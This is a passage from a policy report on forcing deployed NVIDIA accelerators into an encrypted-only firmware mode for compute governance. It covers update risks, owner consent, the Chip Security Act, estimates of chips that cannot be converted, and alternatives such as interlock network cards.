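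Rollback protection also does not protect against flaws in firmware at or above the minimum version. Petrie points out that if NVIDIA releases one flawed version, owners can keep exploiting it on any chip whose minimum has not risen past it. Someone would have to keep looking for flaws, and owners would have to keep installing the fixes. Petrie recommends that researchers without ties to chip makers test the firmware before release, and that a bug bounty reward people who privately report flaws afterwards.

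### Failed updates and late faults

Installation is quick. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2*, for the July 2026 release, gives about 11 minutes to update the tray that holds the eight accelerators. Updating the server's other main components takes another 69 to 85 minutes, which a new VBIOS alone would not require. In a fleet of 10,000 such servers, updating the accelerator trays one at a time would take about 76 days. Updating 100 at a time would take about 18 hours, plus the time to stop jobs and restart the machines.

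Failures are a bigger concern than time. NVIDIA (2024) tells DGX H100 owners to stop all activity on the accelerators before the update, because even a command that displays their status can block the VBIOS update. It also warns that a heavy workload during the update can leave "an unusable component". Dell's *NVIDIA HGX H100 Baseboard update may fail* explains that an update through the remote management controller on Dell's servers can also fail when the server is off, because the controller then does not list the accelerator board.

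NVIDIA does not publish a failure rate, but even a low one would matter in a large fleet. If one accelerator in 1,000 stopped working, a fleet of 80,000 would lose 80. If each of those was in a different eight-accelerator server, 640 accelerators could be out of normal use until technicians made repairs.

Some faults appear only long after an update. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.1* lists a fix for a VBIOS fault that made Blackwell accelerators hang after more than 60 days of continuous running, which a two-week trial would have missed. The owner can ordinarily return to the previous version while waiting for a fix, but once the minimum version has risen, the owner has to wait for NVIDIA to release a newer version.

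This is a good reason to install the firmware first and raise the minimum version later. NVIDIA could first convert a small number of servers of each model and run them for at least three months. It could then install the firmware more widely and raise the minimum in batches. But owners could go back to the old firmware until the minimum was raised, so a regulator would have to rely on frequent attestation until then.

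NVIDIA's automotive chips store two copies of the startup firmware and raise the minimum allowed version only to that of the older copy, so the backup remains usable if the main copy fails. An accelerator would need the same protection, and its backup firmware would also have to allow only encrypted links.

### Repairs and incompatible software

A compulsory mode would make faults harder to diagnose. CC mode disables JTAG debugging and, as Nertney and Mandakolathur explain, limits the server's management controller to basic information about the card's health. Technicians can currently turn the mode off to investigate a fault. After conversion they couldn't, so NVIDIA would have to provide diagnostic tools that work with the mode on, or special repair firmware. Repair firmware would be dangerous if it leaked, so NVIDIA could make each copy work on only one accelerator, as Petrie ties each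 licence to one chip.

The guarantee processor would be another part that can fail. If 1% of them failed each year, a cluster with one in each of 10,000 servers would have about two failures a week. Each failure would stop eight accelerators and could interrupt a training run across the whole cluster. Operators would need certified spares on site. They would also have to convert spare accelerators before using them, because any from an old stockpile would have the old firmware.

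Some software would stop working. In August 2025, NVIDIA listed many functions as incompatible with CC mode, including some methods of sharing host memory and all exchange of data with graphics software. It expected 11 of its own sample programs to fail. Owners who need these functions can now turn CC mode off to use them. If CC mode were compulsory, they would have to rewrite their software or wait for NVIDIA to add support.

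### Fleets that are only partly converted

During a rollout, accelerators that share NVLink connections would have to switch together, because a converted one would reject plaintext from its neighbours. The smallest practical unit to convert would therefore be a whole server in the case of eight-accelerator machines. Converted and unconverted servers could still exchange data over the network if the guarantee processor allowed it, but that would give gradients a route out of the controlled part of the cluster. An operator could avoid having a mixed cluster by converting all of it during one maintenance period.

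NVIDIA normally lets programs built with newer versions of CUDA run on some older drivers, but in August 2025 it did not support this in CC mode. An operator with several generations of accelerators might therefore have to update drivers and training software at the same time as the firmware, or maintain separate versions for each part of the fleet.

Rack-scale systems have more parts to coordinate. NVIDIA's (2025) firmware guide for the GB200 rack gives separate procedures for the trays that hold the accelerators and the trays that hold the NVLink switches. An encrypted-only update might have to update both, and the operator would need a way to recover if only one of those updates succeeded.

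The keys used to verify firmware and peers would also need replacing over the years. In its notes for the ConnectX-8, NVIDIA warned owners that some of the software that loads at startup might fail unless they updated their systems before 27 June 2026 to recognise a new signing authority. A missed key update in an encrypted-only fleet could leave accelerators unable to recognise any guarantee processor. NVIDIA would have to distribute each new key well before the old one expired, and make sure an accelerator stored for a year could still accept the update.

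## Whose consent would the update need?

NVIDIA has to sign an encrypted-only firmware update, because secure boot rejects anything else, and someone with administrator rights on each server has to install it. Server makers and tenants can delay the update or make it more expensive, and a government can order or forbid it where its laws apply.

### Who can block it

NVIDIA has the strongest veto, because only NVIDIA can sign firmware that an H100 will accept. A government could order NVIDIA to sign the update, but it is unsettled whether existing US law allows such an order. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software that would weaken the passcode protection on an iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the FBI dropped the case after it got into the phone another way. A new law could be clearer, at least for a company based in the United States.

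Server makers have less control over the update. Many owners get VBIOS updates from their server's maker, so they would have to wait if it was slow to package or test the new firmware. NVIDIA could avoid this delay by publishing the update itself, as it does for its own DGX servers.

On a rented machine, the cloud operator controls the host and its management controller. The tenant cannot install or stop the update, but bears much of the effect. Suppose a tenant rents 1,000 accelerators for a 30-day training run, and conversion reduces throughput by 12%, the loss in one of the B200 tests. The run then takes 30 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 34.1 days. At an assumed price of $3 per accelerator per hour, the extra 4.1 days cost about $295,000. Who pays depends on the rental contract, and a tenant without a long contract can move to an operator that has not converted.

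The owner's veto is the hardest to get around. An accelerator can start without NVIDIA's permission. It runs the signed firmware it already has, and NVIDIA's release of a newer version doesn't change the chip. Rollback protection doesn't force an update either, because the chip's minimum firmware version rises only after new firmware has been installed. NVIDIA maintains that its accelerators have no remote shutdown and no built-in tracker, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). Even if a hidden update channel existed, an owner could block it by disconnecting the server from outside networks.

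NVIDIA could revoke the certificate behind a chip's attestation, but that would affect only people who check the attestation, so an owner running its own models would lose nothing.

### An owner who wants the protection

A cloud company that sells confidential computing (CC), or a developer worried about theft of its model weights, has good reasons to encrypt. But both can already do so with CC mode, so it is unclear what they would gain from giving up the option to turn encryption off.

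A permanent encrypted-only mode would add little for ordinary customers, for whom attestation is enough. It is more useful for convincing a regulator or a rival. It would also stop a dishonest administrator from switching a machine back to plaintext between customers.

Encrypted-only links would make repairs harder, leave the owner with fewer tools for tuning programs, and make the owner dependent on a guarantee processor. Many security-minded owners might therefore welcome better encryption but refuse to make it permanent. The easiest servers to convert are probably those that already run in CC mode all the time, because their owners have accepted most of the performance loss and adapted their software.

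### An owner who accepts it in exchange for something

NVIDIA's location software, Fleet Intelligence, shows how an optional tool can become a condition of doing business. It collects data from accelerators through a program that the customer installs. When NVIDIA introduced it in December 2025, it was opt-in and could not disable a chip. Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that operators could decline it.

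By November 2026, cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to enrol if they wanted to become official NVIDIA partners, a status that brings preferred access to scarce chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* attributes this to a Bloomberg report and adds that the software was still voluntary for everyone else. On 30 November NVIDIA went further and announced that it would require the software from all neoclouds outside the United States. (Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out accelerators.)

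NVIDIA said the software covers more than 100,000 accelerators but did not disclose any penalties for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. NVIDIA also gave no timetable. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that the software only reads data. It runs on Hopper and Blackwell, but cryptographic attestation is available only on Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin.

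Fleet Intelligence asks little of an owner, who can remove it later. An encrypted-only mode costs throughput and cannot be undone, so NVIDIA or a government would have to offer more in return. Access to new chips is one possibility. Suppose an owner has N accelerators, conversion reduces throughput by a fraction L, and only owners who convert may buy more. The owner comes out ahead in total computing power if it can buy more than

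n = N × L ÷ (1 − L)

comparable accelerators. With 10,000 accelerators and a 12% loss, that is about 1,360. With a 21% loss, it is about 2,660. The formula leaves out the price of the new chips and assumes that the owner cannot get them elsewhere.

Export licences are the obvious place for such a bargain. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began reviewing applications to sell the H200 and similar chips to China case by case. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) sets out the conditions. Applicants must show that the sale will not reduce the production capacity available to US customers and that the buyer has export compliance procedures. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the product's performance and security.

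That test would be a convenient time to install new firmware, since the chips are still in the United States. The published conditions don't cover chips the buyer already has, but a licence could in principle require the buyer to convert those too.

The offer works only while licences are available. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that NVIDIA had stopped selling licensed H200s to China by early December 2026. A bill then before Congress, the AI Overwatch Act, would also block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. If a Chinese company cannot buy new chips even after converting its old ones, it has no commercial reason to convert them.

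Under a treaty, each country would order the companies on its territory to convert their accelerators, in return for the other country doing the same. Owners would then deal with their own government rather than NVIDIA. But a country other than the United States would have to install firmware written and signed by an American company, and it would reasonably worry about what else that firmware did.

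The chip checks only NVIDIA's signature, but the owner can refuse to install an update. The parties could therefore agree that nobody installs an image until both sides' experts have examined it. Inspectors could later use attestation to check that the installed firmware matches the approved version. The experts' approval would work as a second signature as long as each owner controlled installation, but not if NVIDIA could push updates remotely.

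### An owner who refuses

An owner who refuses the update can keep the current VBIOS and an old driver. NVIDIA can make this inconvenient by requiring a newer VBIOS for new drivers, as it already does in one case. In the January 2026 release notes for its Windows data centre driver 582.16, NVIDIA (2026) warns that the driver "will fail to initialize on systems with Hopper GPUs subrevision = 3" whose VBIOS is older than 96.00.68.00.xx, and tells owners to update the VBIOS before installing the driver.

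The warning applies to one hardware subrevision of Hopper, and NVIDIA does not state how many chips belong to it. NVIDIA lists the problem as a known issue, which suggests a compatibility fault rather than a penalty for skipping updates. But an owner with one of these chips and a VBIOS such as 96.00.30.00.01, the version in two of the forum threads, must still update the firmware or stay on an earlier driver.

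An owner can stay on an earlier driver for a long time, because the accelerator still runs the programs that worked before, though the owner misses new features and fixes. NVIDIA usually supports old chips for many years. Driver 582.16 still covers the Maxwell generation, from 2014, and NVIDIA ended support for Kepler, from 2012, only after its 2021 driver branch. Deliberately cutting off unconverted Hopper chips would be much harsher than NVIDIA's normal practice.

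A skilled owner might also remove the check, since much of the driver code that runs on the host is open source. NVIDIA could put the check in the signed GSP firmware instead, but the owner could still go back to an older driver unless the chip rejected the GSP firmware that came with that driver.

| Lever | What a refusing owner loses | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| New drivers that need new firmware | New features and security fixes | Old drivers still work with old firmware |
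| Warranty and repairs | Replacement parts from NVIDIA | The owner can stockpile spares or use other repairers |
| Sales of new chips | A larger or faster fleet | The owner may be barred from buying anyway |
| Revoked certificates | Customers who check attestation | The owner's own work is unaffected |
| Fines, inspection or seizure | Lawful use of the chips | Authorities need jurisdiction and must find the chips |

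These levers work best on owners with continuing ties to NVIDIA, such as large Western cloud companies. Smugglers and their customers are the hardest to influence because they have no warranty to lose and already avoid official channels. A state that wants to train models in secret is in a similar position. So the owners most likely to refuse the update are also the ones a governance scheme would most want to reach. The realistic alternatives are to find and seize their chips, or to wait until the chips wear out or become obsolete.

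### When makers have removed functions after sale

Manufacturers have removed functions from products people had already bought. The consequences depended on whether owners could refuse the change and what the manufacturer had promised them.

Sony sold the PlayStation 3 from 2006 with a feature called OtherOS, which let owners install Linux. In April 2010 Sony removed the feature in update 3.21, citing security. Owners could decline the update, but they then lost access to Sony's online network and to new games that needed the later software.

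The US Air Force was building a supercomputer from more than 1,700 of these consoles. It didn't need Sony's network, so it could keep the old firmware and continue running Linux, but it had difficulty replacing consoles that broke. An AI company with an isolated cluster of Hopper accelerators would be in much the same position.

Other owners sued in California. A federal judge dismissed their case in 2011, but an appeals court revived some of the consumer-protection claims in 2014. Sony settled in 2018 for $3.75 million without admitting fault, and no court made it restore the feature.

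HP gave its customers less choice in September 2016, when firmware it had sent out made many of its OfficeJet printers start rejecting other manufacturers' ink cartridges. HP settled a US class action for $1.5 million and agreed not to turn the restriction back on in the affected models. In 2020 Italy's competition authority fined HP €10 million, partly because the company had not clearly told buyers about the restriction.

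A later American case against HP included small businesses among its plaintiffs. It ended in 2025 with no payment to customers in general, but HP agreed to let owners of certain printers decline updates that contained the restriction. HP's restriction had an obvious commercial motive, which a legally required security update would not have. The case is still a warning about silent updates, because the lack of clear notice was a large part of the complaint.

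Intel's removal of TSX is closer to the data centre case. TSX is a set of processor instructions that can speed up programs in which several tasks share memory. Intel found a fault in it in 2014 and disabled it on affected processors through a microcode update. In 2021 another microcode update turned TSX off by default on several older generations of processors. The removal affected servers as well as home computers, but no prominent court case followed. The function Intel withdrew was unreliable, and owners could also avoid the update. A processor loads its microcode afresh at each start, so an owner who kept the old startup firmware and operating system files kept TSX.

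When NVIDIA limited cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards in 2021, it applied the limit only to new cards. In February it announced that its new RTX 3060 would mine Ethereum at about half its full speed, so that more cards would go to gamers. In May it extended the limit to newly made cards of three other models and told customers it would not limit cards they had already bought. An encrypted-only update would depart from that policy by restricting chips that customers had bought without the restriction.

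NVIDIA had described a secure check between the driver, the chip and its firmware that protected the mining limit. In March 2021, the company accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit on some RTX 3060 systems. The driver was genuine, so nobody had to break the security. One such mistake could undo an encrypted-only mode on any accelerator whose owner saved a copy of the faulty release.

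Most of these disputes depended on consumer law, which protects buyers from misleading claims and unfair terms. Large buyers of AI accelerators usually cannot rely on it, and their rights come mainly from contracts. According to its driver notes, NVIDIA sells its products under its standard terms unless the customer has signed a separate agreement. In the same notes, NVIDIA disclaims warranties and refers to the terms of sale for the limits on its liability.

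A cloud company that spends billions can negotiate its own terms, which might guarantee a level of performance or let it reject updates. A smaller buyer might have neither protection. The outcome of a lawsuit would therefore vary by customer, and the settlements with console and printer owners are a poor guide to it.

Many countries, including the United States and Britain, make it an offence to alter someone else's computer without authorisation, whether the owner is a business or a consumer. If NVIDIA changed a customer's accelerators against the customer's stated wishes, it would risk liability under these laws unless a contract or a new statute allowed the change. An owner who knowingly installed the update would have a much weaker complaint.

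### The kill-switch dispute

At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged security risks in the H20. US lawmakers had recently proposed that advanced chips report their location. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* suggests this proposal fuelled the Chinese concerns.

NVIDIA responded that its chips contain no kill switches or backdoors, and argued that they never should, because hackers and hostile states could exploit a built-in way to disable a chip. It accepted optional tools under the owner's control, such as software for finding a lost phone. Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* quotes NVIDIA as saying that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors".

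By that standard, CC mode is acceptable, but an encrypted-only mode is doubtful because its purpose is to take control of the setting away from the user.

Whether the update would amount to a kill switch depends on who can withdraw approval from the guarantee processor. If NVIDIA permanently paired each accelerator with a processor in the same server, and that processor worked offline, nobody could turn the accelerator off remotely. If the processor needed regular certificates from an outside authority, the authority could stop the accelerator by not renewing them, as a regulator could with Petrie's offline licences.

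A government that promised not to install a kill switch would therefore have to settle this point in the design. Even with the offline version, foreign buyers would have reason to fear that NVIDIA might include a remote shutdown in a later update. They would have to inspect each update to rule that out.

### What the Chip Security Act would reach

The Chip Security Act would require exporters to provide a way to check whether advanced AI chips sent abroad have been diverted to countries such as China. Senators introduced it on 8 May 2025 (U.S. Senate, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House version 42–0 in March 2026 (ZDNet Korea, *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, 2026, citing Bloomberg).

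Supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, reported the plan in July. By 11 November the Senate's defence bill contained the Act, though The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) noted that the Trump administration had not endorsed it. In early December congressional leaders cleared the Act for the final bill with few changes, according to people who spoke to Eastland. Both chambers still had to pass that bill before the Act could become law.

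Huizenga (2026) offered a detailed version to the House on 28 June, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, though the final wording may differ. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips. The mechanism could be firmware that estimates a chip's distance from a trusted server by timing a signal. It could also be an inspection of the data centre, or a regular declaration by a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for, so an owner could comply without changing any firmware.

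The duty begins when someone exports a chip, re-exports it to another country, or transfers it within a foreign country. US export rules define an in-country transfer as a change of end user or end use. For an H100 that left the United States in 2024, the June text would work roughly as follows.

| What happens after the rules take effect | Would the chip need a mechanism? |
|---|---|
| The same owner keeps it in the same country for the same use | Apparently not |
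| The owner sells it to another company in that country | Yes |
| The owner moves it to a different foreign country | Yes |
| The owner brings it back to the United States | No, while it stays there |

So the Act would reach some chips already abroad, but only when they change hands, use or country. A separate clause would let the Commerce Department verify and record the ownership and location of exported chips. It seems broad enough to cover older exports. The clause would help officials find the chips, but would not require anyone to update them.

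The Act is an even weaker basis for encrypted-only links. Under Huizenga's text, it cannot be read as an instruction to require anything that might hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A mode that slows training and does not work with unapproved hosts would probably count. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the Act, wrote that an earlier version "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The narrower June wording only prevents the Act itself from being read as ordering them, and another clause preserves the Commerce Department's other enforcement powers. The department might still try to require encrypted-only links through export licences.

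The dispute over feasibility has shifted in favour of firmware. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the Act's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, recalled NVIDIA's representatives telling him privately that of course they could do it. Foster admitted that they put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not confirm his account.

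Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027, under which each advanced chip would need a licence to operate and would have to check that licence. This is much closer to Petrie's design, and to an encrypted-only mode, than the present Act is. Foster's party won majorities in both chambers in November 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), which may improve the bill's chances. The bill would still need a way to reach chips whose owners will not install new firmware.

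### Should the update be compulsory?

Supporters of compulsion can point out that under a voluntary scheme, a developer that converts its accelerators loses perhaps a tenth or a fifth of its training speed, while a rival that refuses loses nothing. A law requiring both to convert would remove the rival's advantage. Compulsory updates would also take effect sooner than a rule for new chips alone, which would miss the accelerators already in use.

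A firmware update also looks cheap. Transformer cites an estimate by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that an update for location checks would cost under $1 million and take as little as six months to develop. An encrypted-only mode would take more work, but the larger expense would be the lost performance. If an accelerator is worth $20,000 and conversion reduces its throughput by 12%, full compensation would be about $2,400, or $24 million for 10,000 accelerators.

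Owners could object that they paid for a chip that works at full speed with any host, and that a compulsory update would take some of that away. Governments restrict the use of things people already own, usually for safety, and don't always pay for the loss. US courts have not decided whether such a firmware restriction counts as a taking of property that requires compensation. Paying owners would answer much of the objection and encourage them to cooperate, but it would not satisfy an owner whose work depends on plaintext links.

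The objection about trust is harder to answer. NVIDIA and industry groups argue that foreign customers will switch to suppliers such as China's Huawei if they think Washington can control American chips. The Center for AI Safety replies that location checks would increase exports, because the government could safely allow sales to countries where it now fears smuggling. It adds that location software could not read a customer's data or affect how the chip runs.

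That reply doesn't apply to an encrypted-only mode, which does affect how the chip runs. Customers would have to trust a future US government not to use the guarantee processor against them. Independent inspection and an offline design would help. Applying the same rule to chips in the United States, which the Chip Security Act exempts, would also help, because a rule only for foreigners would look like a way to control them, whatever its purpose.

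Sabotage is the most serious of the three objections, because a compulsory update puts the same new code in every chip. A fault in that code could disable a large part of the world's AI capacity, and an attacker with a stolen signing key could do so deliberately. In 2022 hackers stole and leaked internal data from NVIDIA, and other criminals soon used two of the leaked certificates to sign malicious software for Windows. Those certificates were not the keys for accelerator firmware, but the theft shows that attackers are able and willing to steal NVIDIA's secrets.

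Supporters can answer that the same danger exists today, since owners already install firmware that NVIDIA alone signs. A new mode would add to the risk mainly if owners had to install updates quickly and without checking them. A law could instead require that independent reviewers get the code first, and let each owner choose when to install the update over several months. The delay would give an evasive owner time to move chips elsewhere. For a fleet run by known companies in a cooperative country, that risk seems worth accepting to make a mass failure less likely.

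## How many deployed accelerators could not be switched, and what could be done with them?

Estimates by the research institute Epoch AI imply that NVIDIA shipped about 9.5 million AI accelerators between the start of 2022 and late 2025. Roughly 7 million of them are Hopper or Ampere chips, which cannot encrypt all their main links. They make up almost three quarters of NVIDIA's chips from those years but less than half of the computing power, because each Blackwell chip is much faster. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei supplied another 11 million accelerators, and NVIDIA's firmware cannot switch any of those.

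### What each type of chip could encrypt

Blackwell chips can encrypt both main links, PCIe and NVLink, in servers with up to eight accelerators, but NVIDIA hasn't documented such a mode for NVL72 racks. Hopper chips, including the H800 and H20, can encrypt only host traffic. Ampere chips (the A100 and its Chinese version, the A800) can't encrypt either link to the necessary standard, because their partial protection doesn't stop an attacker from altering data. Older NVIDIA generations such as Volta can't either.

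The evidence about NVIDIA's chips doesn't apply to AMD's Instinct, Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium or Huawei's Ascend. Each has its own connection between accelerators, such as AMD's Infinity Fabric or Amazon's NeuronLink, so each would have to go through the same hardware checklist separately. Until someone checks them, it would be premature to count these chips as either able or unable to encrypt their links.

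The accelerators' designers would also have to write and sign the updates. That may be easier to arrange for TPUs and Trainium than for NVIDIA's chips, because Google and Amazon operate most of their own accelerators, so one company could both write the firmware and install it.

### Share of chips and share of computing power

The table adds up Epoch AI's January 2026 estimates of shipments by chip and quarter. It gives computing power in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers with an H100's. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, an A100 as 0.3 and an H20 as 0.15.

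| Chips | Links they could encrypt | Chips shipped (millions) | Share of chips | Computing power (millions of H100-equivalents) | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | All main links, in servers of up to eight | 2.5 | 12% | 6.4 (5.5–7.5) | 35% |
| Hopper (H100, H200, H800, H20) | Host traffic only | 5.9 | 29% | 4.6 (3.9–5.5) | 26% |
| Ampere (A100, A800) | Neither | 1.0 | 5% | 0.3 (0.2–0.4) | 2% |
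| Google TPU | Undetermined | 5.7 | 27% | 3.1 (2.2–4.1) | 17% |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | Undetermined | 3.5 | 17% | 1.9 (no range given) | 10% |
| AMD Instinct | Undetermined | 0.8 | 4% | 1.0 (0.7–1.4) | 6% |
| Huawei Ascend | Undetermined | 1.3 | 6% | 0.7 (0.6–0.9) | 4% |

The ranges are sums of the quarterly 5th and 95th percentiles, so they are too wide if errors in different quarters are unrelated. If every other group is at its central estimate, Blackwell's share of computing power is between 32% and 39%, Hopper's between 23% and 29%, and the TPU's between 13% and 22%. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the estimates are most reliable for NVIDIA and least reliable for Trainium, because NVIDIA discloses more about its sales.

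The table probably understates Blackwell's share, because its NVIDIA figures stop in late October 2025, while those for Amazon and Huawei run to the end of December. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts NVIDIA at over 66% of computing power by the fourth quarter of 2025, compared with 63% in the table. IFP, an American think tank, estimated in December 2025 that Hopper had just over half as much installed computing power as Blackwell, while in the table it has 72% as much.

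The NVIDIA estimates begin in 2022, so they omit A100s sold in 2020 and 2021. The Blackwell figures also don't show how many chips are in NVL72 racks. The share of chips that could encrypt all their links with documented software is therefore below 35%, perhaps well below.

These shares go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, which lists a sales database update on 24 November 2026, reports that computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. If the whole stock grew that much after late 2025, the Hopper chips in the table would now provide about 10% of computing power and the Ampere chips less than 1%. The undetermined group has also grown quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, Google's manufacturing partner, shipped about 800,000 TPUs with 2 million H100-equivalents of computing power, compared with 3.1 million for all the TPUs in the table.

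Whether to count chips or computing power depends on the task. The number of chips largely determines how much work it takes to install updates, fit seals or inspect machines, while computing power determines how large a model the chips can train. The two measures can give very different shares. NVIDIA shipped about 1.5 million H20s, which are a quarter of all Hopper chips but have only 5% of Hopper's computing power. The H20 is more useful for inference than its arithmetic speed suggests, however, because it has fast memory.

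### How long old chips stay at the frontier

Petrie and Aarne, drawing on Epoch AI's data, estimate that an old generation stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one launches. If the manufacturer still has to design the new hardware, they add one to four years:

2.7 + 1 = 3.7 years

3.9 + 4 = 7.9 years

The longer estimate applies to a feature that no current chip has, such as a built-in guarantee processor, and it counts from when the manufacturer begins work. If NVIDIA had started on such a processor at the end of 2026, chips with it would replace today's chips in frontier work between the second half of 2030 and late 2034.

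NVIDIA has already done the design work for NVLink encryption. Blackwell chips began shipping in quantity in late 2024, so by the shorter estimate, Hopper would no longer be used for frontier development by some point between mid-2027 and late 2028.

Epoch AI also measures the time from a chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it. For leading chips since NVIDIA's V100, the median was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. The H100 reached the market in late 2022, so it would pass the median in late 2026. But IFP reports that in December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters, including the top seven, still ran mainly on chips from the H100's Hopper generation. It therefore seems doubtful that Hopper will leave frontier training as early as the median.

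A chip retired from frontier training usually stays in use. Its owner can run finished models or train smaller ones on it, or sell it. Epoch AI thinks many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service.

### A worked example

Suppose the world's total computing power doubles every d months and nobody retires any chips. After t months, the chips that exist today make up this share of the total:

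share = 2^(−t/d)

Epoch AI earlier estimated that the computing power of NVIDIA's chips had grown 2.3 times a year since 2019, which means a doubling about every 10 months. After 33 months, the share would be

2^(−33/10) ≈ 0.10, or 10%

The latest growth rate is a little faster. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. This measures new chips rather than the whole stock, but if sales keep growing at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at the same rate. With a nine-month doubling time,

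2^(−33/9) ≈ 0.08, or 8%

The result depends heavily on the growth rate.

| Doubling time | Today's chips as a share of computing power after 33 months | Time until the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (an earlier Epoch AI estimate for all chips) | 4% | 23 months |
| 9 months (the latest estimate) | 8% | 30 months |
| 10 months | 10% | 33 months |
| 18 months (if growth slowed sharply) | 28% | 60 months |

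Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and any slowdown could reflect a lull before NVIDIA's next generation of chips, Rubin. A shortage of electricity or memory chips could also slow growth. Slower growth would leave old chips with a larger share of the total, though retiring some of them would reduce that share.

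### Why a small share can still matter

Old chips become a smaller share of the total as more chips are sold, but they remain as fast as before. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If the total doubled every nine months, it would reach about 250 million after 33 months. The original 20 million H100-equivalents would then make up 8% of the stock.

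Consider a hidden cluster of 100,000 unconverted H100s, about 2% of all the H100s and H200s in Epoch AI's estimates. Assume that each sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second in training, about 40% of its peak speed with 16-bit numbers. The cluster would reach the 10^26-operation limit from Petrie and Aarne's example in

10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or 29 days

In a world with 250 million H100-equivalents, that cluster would hold 0.04% of all computing power.

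Whether the chips that can't be switched are a problem depends on the purpose of the rule. If two countries each want to stop the other from gaining a lead in AI, the chips' share of total computing power matters most, and chips with a few percent of the total become less of a concern each year. If the rule is meant to keep anyone from training a model with some dangerous ability, the absolute amount of computing power matters. The old chips would then become more of a concern as training methods improve, because reaching the same ability would take less computing power.

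### What each alternative would cover

For chips that can't encrypt every link, the alternatives are to monitor the traffic, enclose the links that carry it, inspect the machines, or take the chips out of use. The table covers the options that leave the chips running.

| Measure | Data from the host | NVLink inside the server | Traffic to other servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network card as interlock | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, but only through that card |
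| Device in a PCIe slot | Can sample accelerator memory | Can sample data once it reaches memory | Can sample but not block |
| Enclosure with an interlock at every exit | Data entering from outside passes the interlock | Shielded, but still in plaintext | Covered |
| Inspection | Checks the wiring on the day | Checks the wiring on the day | Checks the wiring on the day |

The gap at NVLink matters less for rules about very large training runs, because an operator would have to combine many servers to break them. At the speed assumed above, eight H100s in one server would need almost 1,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, and a rack of 72 B200s would need more than 40 years. The traffic that leaves each server or rack is therefore the most important to control.

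The gap matters more for other rules, such as those about what models may do. Eight accelerators are enough to run many large models or to fine-tune one to remove its safety training, and a device that does not monitor this work could not be relied on to enforce such rules.

### Replacing the network card

A network card that acts as an interlock could work with accelerators that have no encryption of their own. It would decrypt incoming traffic, check it against the rules and encrypt traffic leaving for other servers. The accelerator could keep using plaintext over PCIe, so even an A100 would not need new firmware.

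Some of the engineering already exists. Petrie and Aarne point out that Amazon uses its own network cards to isolate virtual machines and has fitted its own cards to NVL72 systems. A network card can also read an accelerator's memory directly, so it could check more than the data passing through it.

The card controls only its own port, so an operator could bypass it by adding a second card in another PCIe slot or by sending gradients through the host to ordinary network equipment. The governance scheme would therefore have to close or monitor every other data path out of the host, including storage drives and the management network.

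TPUs would be harder to cover this way. Google connects thousands of them directly to each other across racks, so much of their training traffic never reaches an ordinary network card. If a TPU cluster's encryption hardware proved poor, the cluster would need interlocks on those direct connections or a very large enclosure.

### Adding a device in a PCIe slot

Putting a guarantee processor in a spare PCIe slot leaves the existing network card in place. Petrie and Aarne note that each tray in an NVL72 rack has eight slots for drives, some of which may be free. NVIDIA also lets other manufacturers' devices read accelerator memory directly, so the guarantee processor could take snapshots of a training run and compare them with what the developer has declared.

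A device that takes snapshots of an accelerator's memory over PCIe could sample only a small part of the accelerator's work. At 55 gigabytes per second, the normal PCIe speed that Yin and Wang measured, copying the 80 gigabytes of memory in an H100 takes about 1.5 seconds. In that time, the H100 can move more than 4,000 gigabytes to and from that memory. The snapshots would include data received over NVLink if it was still in memory, but the device could not stop that data from arriving.

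The reads pass through several components, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker might falsify them.

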